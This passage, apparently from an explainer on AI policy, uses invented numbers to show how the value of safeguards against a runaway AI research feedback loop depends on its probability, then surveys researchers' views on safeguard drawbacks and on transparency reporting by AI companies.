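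To take invented numbers, suppose a harmful explosion would cost 1,000 units, and a safeguard would reduce its probability by a quarter.

| Probability of a harmful explosion | Most that the safeguard is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 units |
| 8% | 20 units |
| 33% | 82.5 units |

A safeguard that costs one unit is worth having in every row, while one that costs 50 is worth having only in the last row. People who disagree widely about the odds can therefore agree on cheap safeguards, and the exact probability matters mainly for expensive ones, such as a long pause.

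Safeguards have drawbacks besides their expense. Chan and colleagues mention that they could delay benefits, and that a government could use badly written rules to slow down every company except a favourite. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that limits could hold back useful work if set too early and fail to help when needed if set too late. Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, later generations will know more and may be better placed to deal with it. This is a good argument for waiting if the danger is decades away, but not if companies could automate most of their research within a few years.

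Researchers agree more on the need for better information. Chan and colleagues make visibility into AI companies their first priority. Almost all of the researchers in the interview study favoured measures based on transparency, although they were split over fixed limits. According to Velikov, Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that reduce uncertainty to ones that restrict who can have the technology. Companies could report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. This would be a small burden compared with a pause, and economists need those figures to estimate how strong the feedback loop is.
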